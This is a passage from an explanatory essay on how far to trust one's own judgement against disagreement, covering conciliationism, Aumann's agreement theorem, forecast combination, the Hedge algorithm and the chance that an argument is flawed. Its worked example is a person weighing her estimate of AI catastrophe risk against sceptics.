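There is also reason to suspect that Ruth's errors favour what she already believes. Hannon, in *Skepticism, Fallibilism, and Rational Evaluation*, describes Irena, who reads up on whether the death penalty deters murder, concludes that it doesn't, and can give good reasons. If she already opposed the death penalty on moral grounds, she was probably harder on the studies that found a deterrent effect, and she will sincerely believe that the evidence persuaded her. Ruth could be in the same position, and so could a sceptic who builds AI for a living. Rereading the arguments would then confirm what each of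 them already thought.

Millican rejects the regress on different grounds, arguing that nobody has a duty to keep going. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a wrong answer will cost him $1,000. If he knows from marked work that he gets 95% of such equations right, it makes sense to pay $50 for insurance. He could then ask how good he is at estimating his own accuracy, but this would help only if he had a record of such estimates. If they had usually been three points too high, he should lower the 95% to 92%, but his answer to the equation would stay the same. Beyond that he has no data, and further reflection is likely to be less reliable than the judgement it is supposed to correct. Ruth lacks data even at the first step, when she asks how reliable she is.

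### Feeling clear-headed

Christensen, who credits the hypoxia (lack of oxygen) example to Adam Elga, gives a laboratory version of the pilot Aisha's predicament. A volunteer in a chamber does a calculation and is confident of the result. The experimenters then tell him that the air in the chamber contains too little oxygen and explain how this affects people's reasoning.

His feeling of clear-headedness is now no evidence that he calculated correctly, because he would feel the same if he were impaired. If he knows that people in his situation get the right answer one time in six, he should give his own answer a credence of about one in six, even if he made no mistake. Repeating the sum inside the chamber would not help much, because the same shortage of oxygen would affect the second attempt.

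The volunteer also has to work out that he should lower his confidence while he is in the chamber. He can't distrust all of his reasoning, since he needs some of it to respond to the warning. The best he can do is rely on the abilities that thin air is least likely to have impaired. Remembering a simple statistic is probably safer than doing a long calculation. Ruth has to make a similar choice without a statistic.

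### A modest rule applied to itself

Conciliationism is one application of a general principle that Christensen calls Modest Believing, under which a person's confidence should reflect the evidence that they are fallible. He thinks the principle applies even to a philosopher whose new theory nobody has yet had the chance to dispute, since other philosophers have disputed every interesting theory so far. But Modest Believing is itself an interesting theory that philosophers dispute, so if it is true, nobody should be very confident of it.

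Hume noticed something similar about scepticism. A sceptic can attack reason only by using reason, so the more the attack weakens reason's authority, the weaker the attack itself becomes. Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that conciliationism defeats itself once equally able philosophers disagree about it. Gregory Lewis's strong modesty is especially vulnerable to this objection, because it implies that his own belief in it should count no more than any one peer's.

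Suppose Ruth accepts the rule, meets one sceptic whom she considers her equal, and drops from 60% to about 30%. She then learns that half of all competent philosophers reject the rule and would have her stay at 60%. If she gives the two camps equal weight, she should go back up to 45%. But this compromise is also disputed. If half the philosophers reject it too and favour standing firm, she should go up to 52.5%. If she kept deferring in this way over each new compromise, her confidence would approach the 60% she started with.

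Elga illustrates the problem with an example, quoted by Littlejohn, about two consumer magazines. *Consumer Reports* recommends only toaster X, and *Smart Shopper* recommends only toaster Y. If *Consumer Reports* also calls itself worthless and tells readers to follow *Smart Shopper*, no reader can follow all of its advice. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) proposes that conciliationists should move toward opposing views on most subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. He answers the charge of special pleading with another story, in which *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row and a reader accuses the editors of going easy on themselves. The editors can reply that recommending a toaster means presenting the recommendation as a good one, which they cannot consistently do while calling a rival's contrary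 advice better.

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) that it is unreasonable to adopt a method of forming beliefs unless the method, applied to itself, rates itself at least as accurate as any rival. Someone who fully trusted a method that rated a rival higher would have to switch to the rival. But this requirement is easy to meet. Believing whatever a guru says meets it as long as the guru claims to be the best guide available. So the requirement can't decide between methods that each recommend themselves.

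Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, doubts that the requirement holds for people who work in groups. If 99 jurors each judge 60% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Each juror then knows of a method far more reliable than her own, but the majority does so well only because the jurors keep judging by their own different standards. Still, a juror need not believe her own verdict, since she can vote on her own impression and believe the majority once the votes are counted.

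Many philosophers still find Elga's exemption arbitrary. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that both the appeal to consistency and a second defence, by Pittard, fail. Christensen objects using the example of Twyla, who follows the exempted rule. She is unsure about a puzzle in decision theory because the experts disagree about it, but she stays certain of her rule about disagreement however many experts reject it, even though she reached both opinions by the same kind of thinking. She has no modest way to explain how she found the truth about rationality when so many specialists missed it. And if consistency is enough to earn an exemption, her steadfast opponents can claim one for their rule too.

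### A student who doubts her own rule

Christensen would rather leave the rule without an exemption and accept that people who follow it may come to doubt it. In his example, a new philosophy student named Modini is 95% sure that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone who has already predicted your choice offers you one box or two. She then learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and over 20% would take only one box, so she lowers her credence to 75%.

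Next she meets the senior members of a philosophy club, who tell her that rational people rely on the judgement of their own minds and ignore evidence that they are fallible. Christensen calls this view Authentic Believing, illustrates it with quotations from Ayn Rand, and assumes that it is false. Modini has good reason to think that these older students know more about rationality than she does, so she modestly concludes that they are probably right. But she keeps her credence at 75%, even though she now considers it probably irrational. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and many think it can never be rational.

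The obvious defence of Modini is that she would rather be right than rational. Christensen defended akrasia along these lines in an earlier paper but now thinks the defence fails. Modini has seen that people's first impressions of philosophical arguments often mislead them, so she expects a modest credence to be more accurate than an authentic one. This even meets David Lewis's requirement, which concerns how accurate a method is by its own estimate, not whether it is rational by its own standard.

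It is hard to say what makes a credence of 75% accurate. One answer is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure the distance from the credence. Another is to square that distance, as the popular Brier score does. Suppose a second student, Armod, is also 75% confident in taking both boxes. The table gives the inaccuracy he should expect from each of three credences, where lower is better.

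| Credence | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 0.95 | 0.275 | 0.2275 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Armod's own credence comes out best on the squared measure, but on the plain distance he should expect an authentic 95% to be more accurate than his 75%, and complete certainty to be more accurate still. If the club members favour the plain distance, Armod has to defer to them about that as well, because the right measure is another disputed philosophical question. He can then no longer say that his modest credence is the more accurate one. He might also meet philosophers who deny that a credence can be accurate at all.

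Christensen concludes that Armod never needed the defence. Someone who has seen a die land on two in a sixth of its throws should have a credence of one in six that the next throw will be a two, and he needs no theory of accuracy to reach it. Likewise, the volunteer in the chamber only needs to know that people short of oxygen often become sure of wrong answers.

On this account, akrasia is usually irrational, but for a reason that has little to do with the concept of rationality. Christensen imagines a man called Stu who learns that he is hypoxic, admits that his confidence in a calculation is probably irrational, and keeps it anyway. Stu is making a mistake because evidence of hypoxia is evidence that his answer may be wrong, and it would be just as much of a mistake if he had no concept of rationality. But when Armod learns that his 75% credence is inauthentic, he learns nothing about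 whether to take both boxes. This should affect his credence no more than learning that a die is red should affect his credence that it will land on two.

This is a good reply to the charge that modesty cannot survive being applied to itself, but the example assumes that modesty is correct and so doesn't show it. The reply is also easier to make against Authentic Believing than against the views conciliationists actually face. Kelly thinks splitting the difference throws away evidence about the question. If Ruth came to believe he was right, she would have some reason to think her compromise of 30% was too far from the truth, and she couldn't dismiss that as she might dismiss the color of a die. So she can follow a rule without being sure it is correct, but she can't ignore every argument against it.

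### Self-trust without proof

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, attacked Hume's regress argument but accepted that reason cannot be defended by reason, as *Scepticism with regard to Reason* recounts. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), builds on a similar admission. Nobody can show that their faculties are reliable without using them, so every inquiry depends on some trust in oneself that no argument can fully justify. Foley thinks that if we trust ourselves without proof, we owe other people some trust too, because their faculties are much like our own and we got many of our opinions from them. He allows that our own contrary opinion can cancel that trust in a particular case, which conciliationists would dispute.

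In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, accepts that someone who asks why she should trust her brain can only use her brain to answer. He thinks she should examine it as critically as she can, using everything she knows, including how brains go wrong. He says this differs from assuming the conclusion because she might find a fault. But he also imagines creatures who expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. Their method supports itself, and no argument they would accept could talk them out of it.

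People can still correct their errors without first proving that they are reliable. Christensen mentions evidence that men mark papers differently depending on whether the name at the top sounds male or female. A teacher may find no such bias by introspection, but he can cover the names. This removes one source of error, even if he could never have noticed it himself. It does not prove that his marks are fair, and he had to trust his own reading of the evidence to think of doing it.

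Someone who gets feedback can do more. Roush and colleagues describe a rule for correcting one's confidence by one's track record. If claims she holds with 90% confidence have come true 70% of the time, she should lower her confidence in such claims to 70%. If the claims she then puts at 70% come true 75% of the time, she should move to 75%. She still has to judge which past cases are similar enough to count, but her opinion of herself does not affect how they turned out.

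Ruth cannot do this for catastrophes, but she can do something like covering the names. For each of the five steps, she could ask people who know about it to estimate its probability, without telling them what argument it belongs to. She couldn't prove that their estimates were good, but nobody could have adjusted them to reach 60% or to stay below 1%.

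## Mathematical results on combining one's own estimate with others'

Suppose Ruth has written other people's estimates next to her own and now wants to combine them into one number. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proved many results about how to do this, but the results hold only if she already knows certain things. Their most surprising result is that she and a sceptic could not keep disagreeing if both were ideal reasoners.

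### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence and never show it to each other. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability for every way the world might be. When she learns something, she drops the possibilities it rules out and scales up the rest until they add up to one again. Two people with the same prior would therefore have the same credences if they had the same information. Their credences are common knowledge if each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

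He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who gets heads should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who gets tails should give it 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can tell what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Here the result is the average of their estimates, but if both had got heads, both would have said 2/3 and then moved up to 3/4.

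Two people can know each other's numbers and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ruth and a sceptic consider the claim that it is either the 1 or the 4. The dealer tells Ruth only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells the sceptic only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Ruth knows it is low and gives the claim 1/2, while the sceptic knows it is not the 4 and gives the claim 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but the sceptic can't tell that Ruth knows his. He thinks the card might be the 3, in which case she would not know whether the dealer had told him it was the 4.

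Now they tell each other their estimates. The sceptic says "1/3", which Ruth already knew. But if the dealer had told her that the card was high, she would now realise that it was the 3 and lower her estimate to zero. She repeats "1/2" instead, so the sceptic learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 as well.

The general proof is nearly as short. Some set of possibilities is consistent with what is public between Ruth and the sceptic. Ruth's private information narrows that set, but her credence must be the same number, p, whatever that information is, because otherwise her credence would not be public. The probability of the claim given only the public information is the average of her credence over all those cases, so it is also p. By the same argument, it equals the sceptic's credence, q. Since the two share a prior, this is the same probability for both, and p equals q.

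Ruth cannot use this procedure because she doesn't know her own prior, the sceptic's prior, or how much evidence supports his 1%. In a second version of the coin story, neither person knows how many tosses the other made, so someone whose estimate is 2/3 may have seen one head, or three heads and a tail. They will still agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates, but only because they also share a prior about the number of tosses.

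### How little talk agreement takes

Perhaps people disagree only because they never have time to finish the conversation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected this to be the explanation and proved that it isn't. His two Bayesians take turns announcing their current credences, and each revises after every announcement. Their credences will come within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most this many messages:

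1 / (δ × ε²)

They need at most 1,000 messages to have a 90% probability of getting within 0.1 of each other, however much each of them knows. This is because, while their credences differ by more than the target gap ε (here 0.1), the announcements keep moving them by about ε in unpredictable directions. A credence moving this way reaches 0 or 1, where it can no longer change, after about 1/ε² steps.

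Such conversations would sound odd. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice tells him that she gives them 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%. Hanson (2002) proved a general version of this in *Disagreement is unpredictable*. If people share a prior, none of them can publicly predict whether someone else's next estimate will be above or below their own. But Ruth can tell the sceptic her estimate of 60% and correctly announce that his next estimate will still be far lower, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false of her and the sceptic.

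People can also agree and be wrong. Two people who ignored all their evidence and said 50% would agree without exchanging a message. Aaronson's 90% is a probability under the shared prior, so both people expect to agree, but it guarantees nothing if that prior is badly wrong about the world. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions as open: when people can reach agreement with a feasible amount of computing, and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) has since made progress on the first, with efficient protocols that need no assumptions about how the data arise.

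What people announce also matters. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that when agents state only which action they think best, there is no limit, even in simple problems, to how much they may have to say before they agree. Ruth and a sceptic would be in that position if they told each other only "stop" and "carry on".

### What a lasting disagreement implies about the people

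Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that if ideal reasoners would agree and real people don't, the fault may lie with the people. They first show that many of the assumptions behind Aumann's agreement theorem can be weakened. For example, the two people need not know each other's exact estimates, only that one is at least as high as the other. If they are slightly unsure whether both are honest, they can disagree only slightly. They can even have many biases, provided that each has a rational core that allows for the unreliability of the rest of the mind's judgments.

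The remaining explanation for disagreement is that people have different priors. Cowen and Hanson think that most people's priors include the belief that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. People readily condemn such self-flattery in others. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it depends on priors that the people disagreeing would not accept from anyone else. They conclude that most disagreements are dishonest by this definition, although the people involved usually believe what they say.

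Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare the exceptions must be. If one person in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker who accepted all this, and each of two billion people had a hundred long conversations with random partners, about a thousand pairs should have stopped disagreeing. They know of none, except perhaps among cult members and fans, though a thousand pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss.

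Ruth may accept that somebody is at fault without knowing whether it is her. Cowen and Hanson suggest that people look for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. They would then disagree only with those who show more of these signs than they do themselves. Cowen and Hanson admit that a self-deceiver would pick whichever signs favoured him, and that they have "no general recipe for how to proceed".

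### Where different starting points come from

Ruth could reply that she and the sceptic never shared a prior. Aaronson ends up taking this view. He points out that a Sunday school teacher is to some extent giving five-year-olds their prior, rather than helping them update a shared prior over all possible religions. He suggests that people's priors are a large part of what makes them different people.

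Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, answers by asking how each person came by their prior. If you learned that you were convinced that fleas sing only because experimenters had altered your brain, you would probably want to give up the conviction. He thinks that priors people get by ordinary accident deserve similar scrutiny. He imagines Ruth before she has a prior, when she has only a "pre-prior", a set of beliefs about the world and about which priors nature will give to whom. Her actual prior should match what the pre-prior implies once she learns how nature distributed the priors:

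her pre-prior probability of a claim, given everyone's priors = her prior probability of the claim

Suppose one form of a gene gives people a prior of 80% on some claim and another form gives them a prior of 20%. Ruth inherits the first form by chance and her brother inherits the second. Which form she inherited has nothing to do with whether the claim is true, so learning which one she has should not change her pre-prior probability for the claim. If that probability was 50%, her prior should also be 50%, and so should her brother's if he had the same pre-prior.

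To keep her 80%, she would have to believe that the process that formed her priors tended to make them higher for claims that are more likely to be true, and that her brother's priors are linked to the truth only through hers. In Hanson's example, two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is finite, and each would have to believe the same about his own priors and the other's. What we know about genetics and upbringing gives neither astronomer a reason to believe this.

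This is a good argument against the excuse that Ruth is simply more pessimistic by nature than the sceptic. But it doesn't tell her what prior to adopt instead. The 50% in the example was an assumption, and for AI she would have to guess what she would have believed before she had any outlook. Aaronson adds that working out what you would think from someone else's starting point is different from coming to think it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", but treats the common prior as a crux of some arguments for modesty. The argument also does not apply to what Ruth and the sceptic have learned since birth, which counts as information. If they do share a prior, Aumann's theorem means that differences in information cannot keep them in disagreement.

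### The best weight on one's own estimate

Statisticians can do without priors if they know how large people's errors are and how far those errors go together. Suppose Ruth and an expert each estimate some quantity, and both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. The typical size of an error (its standard deviation) is s1 for Ruth and s2 for the expert. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and approaches 1 as they come to rise and fall together. If Ruth puts a weight of w on her own estimate and 1 − w on the expert's, the expected squared error of the result is:

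w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

The third term comes from the errors they share. To find the weight that makes the whole expression as small as possible, one sets its derivative with respect to w to zero and solves for w:

w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces such "optimal" weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. If two people are equally accurate, the formula gives each a weight of 1/2 at any correlation below 1, much as the diners in the restaurant would expect. Now suppose Ruth's errors are typically twice as large as the expert's, so s1 is 2 and s2 is 1. Ruth estimates 103 and the expert estimates 100.

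| Correlation r | Weight on Ruth's estimate | Combined estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 99 | 0.89 |

If their errors are unrelated, Ruth's estimate deserves a fifth of the weight even though she is much less accurate, because her mistakes sometimes cancel the expert's. At a correlation of 0.5, her estimate adds nothing and she should copy the expert. This happens whenever r equals s2/s1. At 0.8, most of what misleads the expert misleads Ruth too, and more strongly, so her estimate helps show which way the expert has gone wrong. If it is 3 above the expert's, something has probably pulled both upwards, so the best estimate is lower than either of theirs.

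Ruth has to estimate s1 herself, and she will be tempted to make it too small. Suppose the errors are unrelated and she believes she is as accurate as the expert, when her typical error is really 2 and the expert's is 1. She will give her own estimate half the weight instead of a fifth, and the combined estimate will have a typical error of 1.12. She would have done better to use the expert's estimate alone.

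Forecasters with long records can measure these quantities, but even they often do worse with carefully estimated weights than with a simple average. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes an explanation of this "forecast combination puzzle" by Smith and Wallis. The estimated weights contain errors, and if the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them can add more error than it removes. Correlations are especially hard to estimate, and according to *Forecast combinations*, large studies found that methods that ignored them did better than methods that tried to account for them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still says the Bates–Granger weights perform poorly. These results support simple averages among forecasters of similar skill, but Ruth would first need to know that her skill is similar.

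With credences, even "equal weight" is ambiguous. The midpoint between Ruth's 60% and a sceptic's 1% is about 30%. But she could also average their odds, 3 to 2 and 1 to 99, by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives about 1 to 8, or 11%. The formula can't be used to choose between these methods, because nobody can observe how far a credence about a single event was from the right one.

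### How many experts a crowd is worth

Shared error matters even more in a crowd. Suppose n experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The part of their errors that is unrelated averages out as the crowd grows, but the shared part remains. The variance of the average error is (1 + (n − 1)·r)/n times that of one expert, so the crowd is only as good as this many independent experts:

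n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyses this kind of equivalence between dependent sources and a smaller number of independent ones. The table gives some values.

| Correlation r | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
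| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation r between experts' errors is 0.3, a hundred experts are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and the last ninety add little more than half an independent expert. A group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent experts.

If Ruth is as accurate as each of the hundred sceptics and her errors are unrelated to theirs, they outweigh her by only 3.3 to 1, and her own estimate deserves a weight of about 23%. If she is equally accurate but her errors are as strongly correlated with theirs as theirs are with one another, her estimate deserves a weight of only 1 in 101, the same as under Gregory Lewis's strong modesty. If she averages credences with these weights and every sceptic is at 1%, she arrives at about 15% in the first case and below 2% in the second. The fact that the sceptics all think alike therefore justifies giving her own estimate more weight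 only if she doesn't make the same mistakes they do.

Someone also has to guess r. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested ways of getting people to judge correlations. They found that training and experience with the variables helped somewhat, and that averaging the results of several methods could also help. Nobody has experience of how errors about AI catastrophe are correlated, because nobody knows yet who is wrong. The guess matters a great deal, because the hundred sceptics are worth nine independent experts if r is 0.1 but only three if r is 0.3.

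### Keeping score with oneself among the advisers

Computer scientists study a problem called prediction with expert advice. A learner hears several advisers on each question in a long series, makes a prediction, and then finds out the answer. Ruth can count her own impression as one adviser and a sceptic as another. She doesn't need to share a prior with the sceptic, or know how large the advisers' errors are or how they correlate. The best-known method is the Hedge algorithm.

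1. Give each adviser the same weight, so 0.5 each.
2. Predict the weighted average of the advisers' predictions.
3. When the answer arrives, give each adviser a loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that sets how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
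5. Go on to the next question.

For two advisers and 1,000 questions, a good choice of η is 0.074. Suppose that on the first question Ruth gives an event a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 1%. Hedge predicts about 30%. If the event does not happen, Ruth's loss is 0.36 and the sceptic's is almost zero, so Ruth's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.493. After a hundred questions with the same forecasts and outcome, her weight is about 0.06.

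Hedge shifts its weights gradually, which avoids a problem with the simpler rule of copying whichever adviser has done best so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls that rule "follow the leader". If each adviser fails just after taking the lead, someone who follows the leader repeatedly does badly.

The usual measure of success is cumulative regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single adviser. For N advisers and T questions, with η chosen well and a loss such as squared error, Hedge's regret is at most:

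√(T × ln N / 2)

This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. With two advisers and 1,000 questions, the limit is 18.6, or about 0.019 a question. Ruth would do almost as well as the better of herself and the sceptic, without having to decide which was better.

On a single question, the limit on regret is 0.59, which is a weak guarantee because no loss can exceed 1. Taking the midpoint already keeps the regret to 0.5 or less, and Hedge does this on the first question because neither adviser has a record yet. So if there is only one question, the answer depends on the starting weights, which Ruth has to choose herself.

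Starting weights matter much less over a long series of questions. Suppose Ruth starts with a weight of 0.99 on herself and 0.01 on the sceptic. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) gives a limit on loss for unequal starting weights. For squared error with η at 1/2, it implies that her total loss will exceed the sceptic's by at most 2 × ln(1/0.01), or about 9.2. Over 1,000 questions, that is less than 0.01 a question.

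In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to answer another of Hume's doubts, about why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. Schurz proposes weighting methods of prediction by their past success, which he calls meta-induction. In the long run, meta-induction does about as well as the best method available to it, whatever the world is like, so there is a reason to use it that does not assume that induction works. Scientific methods have done better so far, so meta-induction gives them more weight, but it would come to favour clairvoyants if they predicted better than scientists. This avoids much of the circularity that troubled Hume, although people who use meta-induction still have to trust their arithmetic and their records of who was right.

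Hedge does less for Ruth's question about catastrophe, which falls outside any series of questions she could score. It guarantees only that she will do nearly as well as the best adviser on her list, and she decides who is on the list and which questions count. Even if her own weight rose to 0.8 on narrower questions about AI, the theorem would not establish whether she deserved the same weight on catastrophe.

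## How much a convincing argument should change a belief

Ruth's own impression of 60% depends on a five-step argument that convinced her. She can treat the fact that it convinced her as evidence. The likelihood ratio of that evidence depends on how often arguments convince her when their conclusions are true, compared with how often they do when their conclusions are false.

Suppose she put the probability of a catastrophe at 5% before she heard the argument. Out of a thousand claims that start at 5%, about 50 are true and 950 are false. If she finds 60% of the arguments for true claims convincing, and 40% of those for false ones, she ends up convinced of 30 true claims and 380 false ones. Only about 7% of the claims that convinced her are true, so her credence should rise to about 7%. If she instead finds only 6% of the arguments for false claims convincing, she ends up convinced of the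 same 30 true claims but just 57 false ones, and her credence should rise to about 34%.

The argument may feel the same to her in both cases. She would also gain little by getting better at recognising good arguments. Even if she were convinced by every argument for a true claim, her credence would stay below 12% while she was still convinced by 40% of arguments for false ones.

An argument that fails to convince Ruth is evidence too. Readers disputed this in the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay in which Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defends Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against a critical review. One reader said that when leading experts write a whole book without convincing evidence, this counts against their claim. Harms replied that missing proof is a reason to disbelieve something only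 if we would expect to have the proof if it were true. Both points are consistent with the arithmetic. With rates of 60% and 6%, an unconvincing argument should lower Ruth's credence from 5% to about 2%. If nobody could demonstrate the danger in advance, the two rates are closer together and her credence should hardly change.

### When false arguments sound as good as true ones

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young and finding it plainly right. He then found the rebuttals plainly right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. This ended when he read other cranks, who traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. Each seemed to have practically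 proved their theory, but at most one of them could be right. Alexander learned that false arguments about ancient history convince him most of the time, even though he hadn't found out which theory, if any, was true.

He now accepts what professors of archaeology think and refuses to let arguments change his mind on the subject. He calls this the correct Bayesian response, and it is correct if false arguments convince him exactly as often as true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a credence of 5% stays at 5%. But his experience with the cranks shows only that he accepts many false arguments, and he may accept true ones slightly more often. He also says he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, which the arithmetic doesn't support, because a credence of 5% is still a one in twenty chance. That chance hardly matters for the chronology of the Bronze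 Age, but the same chance of an AI catastrophe would justify a great deal of work.

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people need to apply it more widely, because politicians and swindlers could otherwise talk them into anything. For them that means rejecting any belief that sounds weird, though he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Although people who never learn the habit are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, he is glad they exist, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

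Ruth can use Alexander's test to check whether she should distrust her own reasoning about AI risk. If she reads the best case for alarm, then the best reply, then the reply to that, and agrees each time with whatever she read last, she should change her belief very little. She could also read old arguments for disasters that never came and count how many would have convinced her. AI systems may make such mistakes more common, and experimenters have begun to measure how well these systems persuade people. If she fails the test, she has no equivalent of the archaeologists to fall back on, so even someone drawn to Gregory Lewis's strong modesty would have to decide whom to defer to.

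### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even if Ruth is a good judge of arguments, this one may contain a flaw that she missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that. They imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the reader wants to know the chance of a catastrophe. The sum they use is the one with which Roush and colleagues answered Hume, applied to a published argument instead of a person's reasoning. Here X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound:

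P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The probability of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

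Making the report's number smaller would barely change the overall risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking in Oxford put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument also had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would again leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

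One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A bug in a short search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying three probabilities: that the background theory is good enough, that the model is good enough given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

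They point out that extremely high estimates should fall for the same reason that extremely low ones should rise. Suppose an argument implies a 95% risk of AI catastrophe, Ruth gives it a 60% chance of being sound, and she would put the risk at 5% if it were not:

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59

Her credence should be about 59%. This depends partly on the 5% risk she would estimate without the argument. If that estimate were 50%, her credence should be 77%. The same calculation works for a sceptic. If he has an argument that the risk is one in a million, is 90% sure that it is sound, and would otherwise say 5%, his credence should be about 0.5%.

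In Ord and colleagues' examples, the correction hardly affects a middling estimate such as 10%, because they assume that a flaw is very unlikely. Arguments about AI are much less secure, so the correction can matter for an estimate of any size. With the same 60% and 5%, it would lower the 59% from Ruth's own five steps to 37%. But if she gave each step 90% instead of 98% because she suspected a hidden mistake, she has already allowed for some of that doubt and should not count that part again.

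### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more general safeguard in 2014. He contrasted two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever follows, however strange. In cluster thinking, the person considers what several perspectives imply and limits how much any one of them can affect the decision. Perspectives that seem less reliable get lower limits, which hold however extreme the conclusion. Karnofsky thought cluster thinking was better for making decisions, though he preferred sequence thinking for coming up with ideas.

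Suppose Ruth gives the argument for catastrophe at most 20% of the weight in her estimate. The argument implies a 95% chance, while her other perspectives, such as the record of past predictions of doom and the opinions of people she respects, average 2%. Her estimate is then about 21%. The limit protects her from a crank who claims that the whole future of the universe depends on her sending him ten dollars, because raising the stakes does not give his argument more weight.

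If the argument is right, the limit can keep Ruth from acting on it. Better evidence could raise the 95% to 99.9%, but that would raise her belief only from 20.6% to 21.6%. If an expensive precaution is worth taking only above 30%, this argument will never be enough for her to take it, even if someone turns the argument into a proof. She can reduce this problem by raising the limit as other people check the argument and fail to find a flaw, much as P(A) would rise in Ord and colleagues' formula. But she then needs to judge how well they checked it, because a crank will also say that his theory has survived years of checking.

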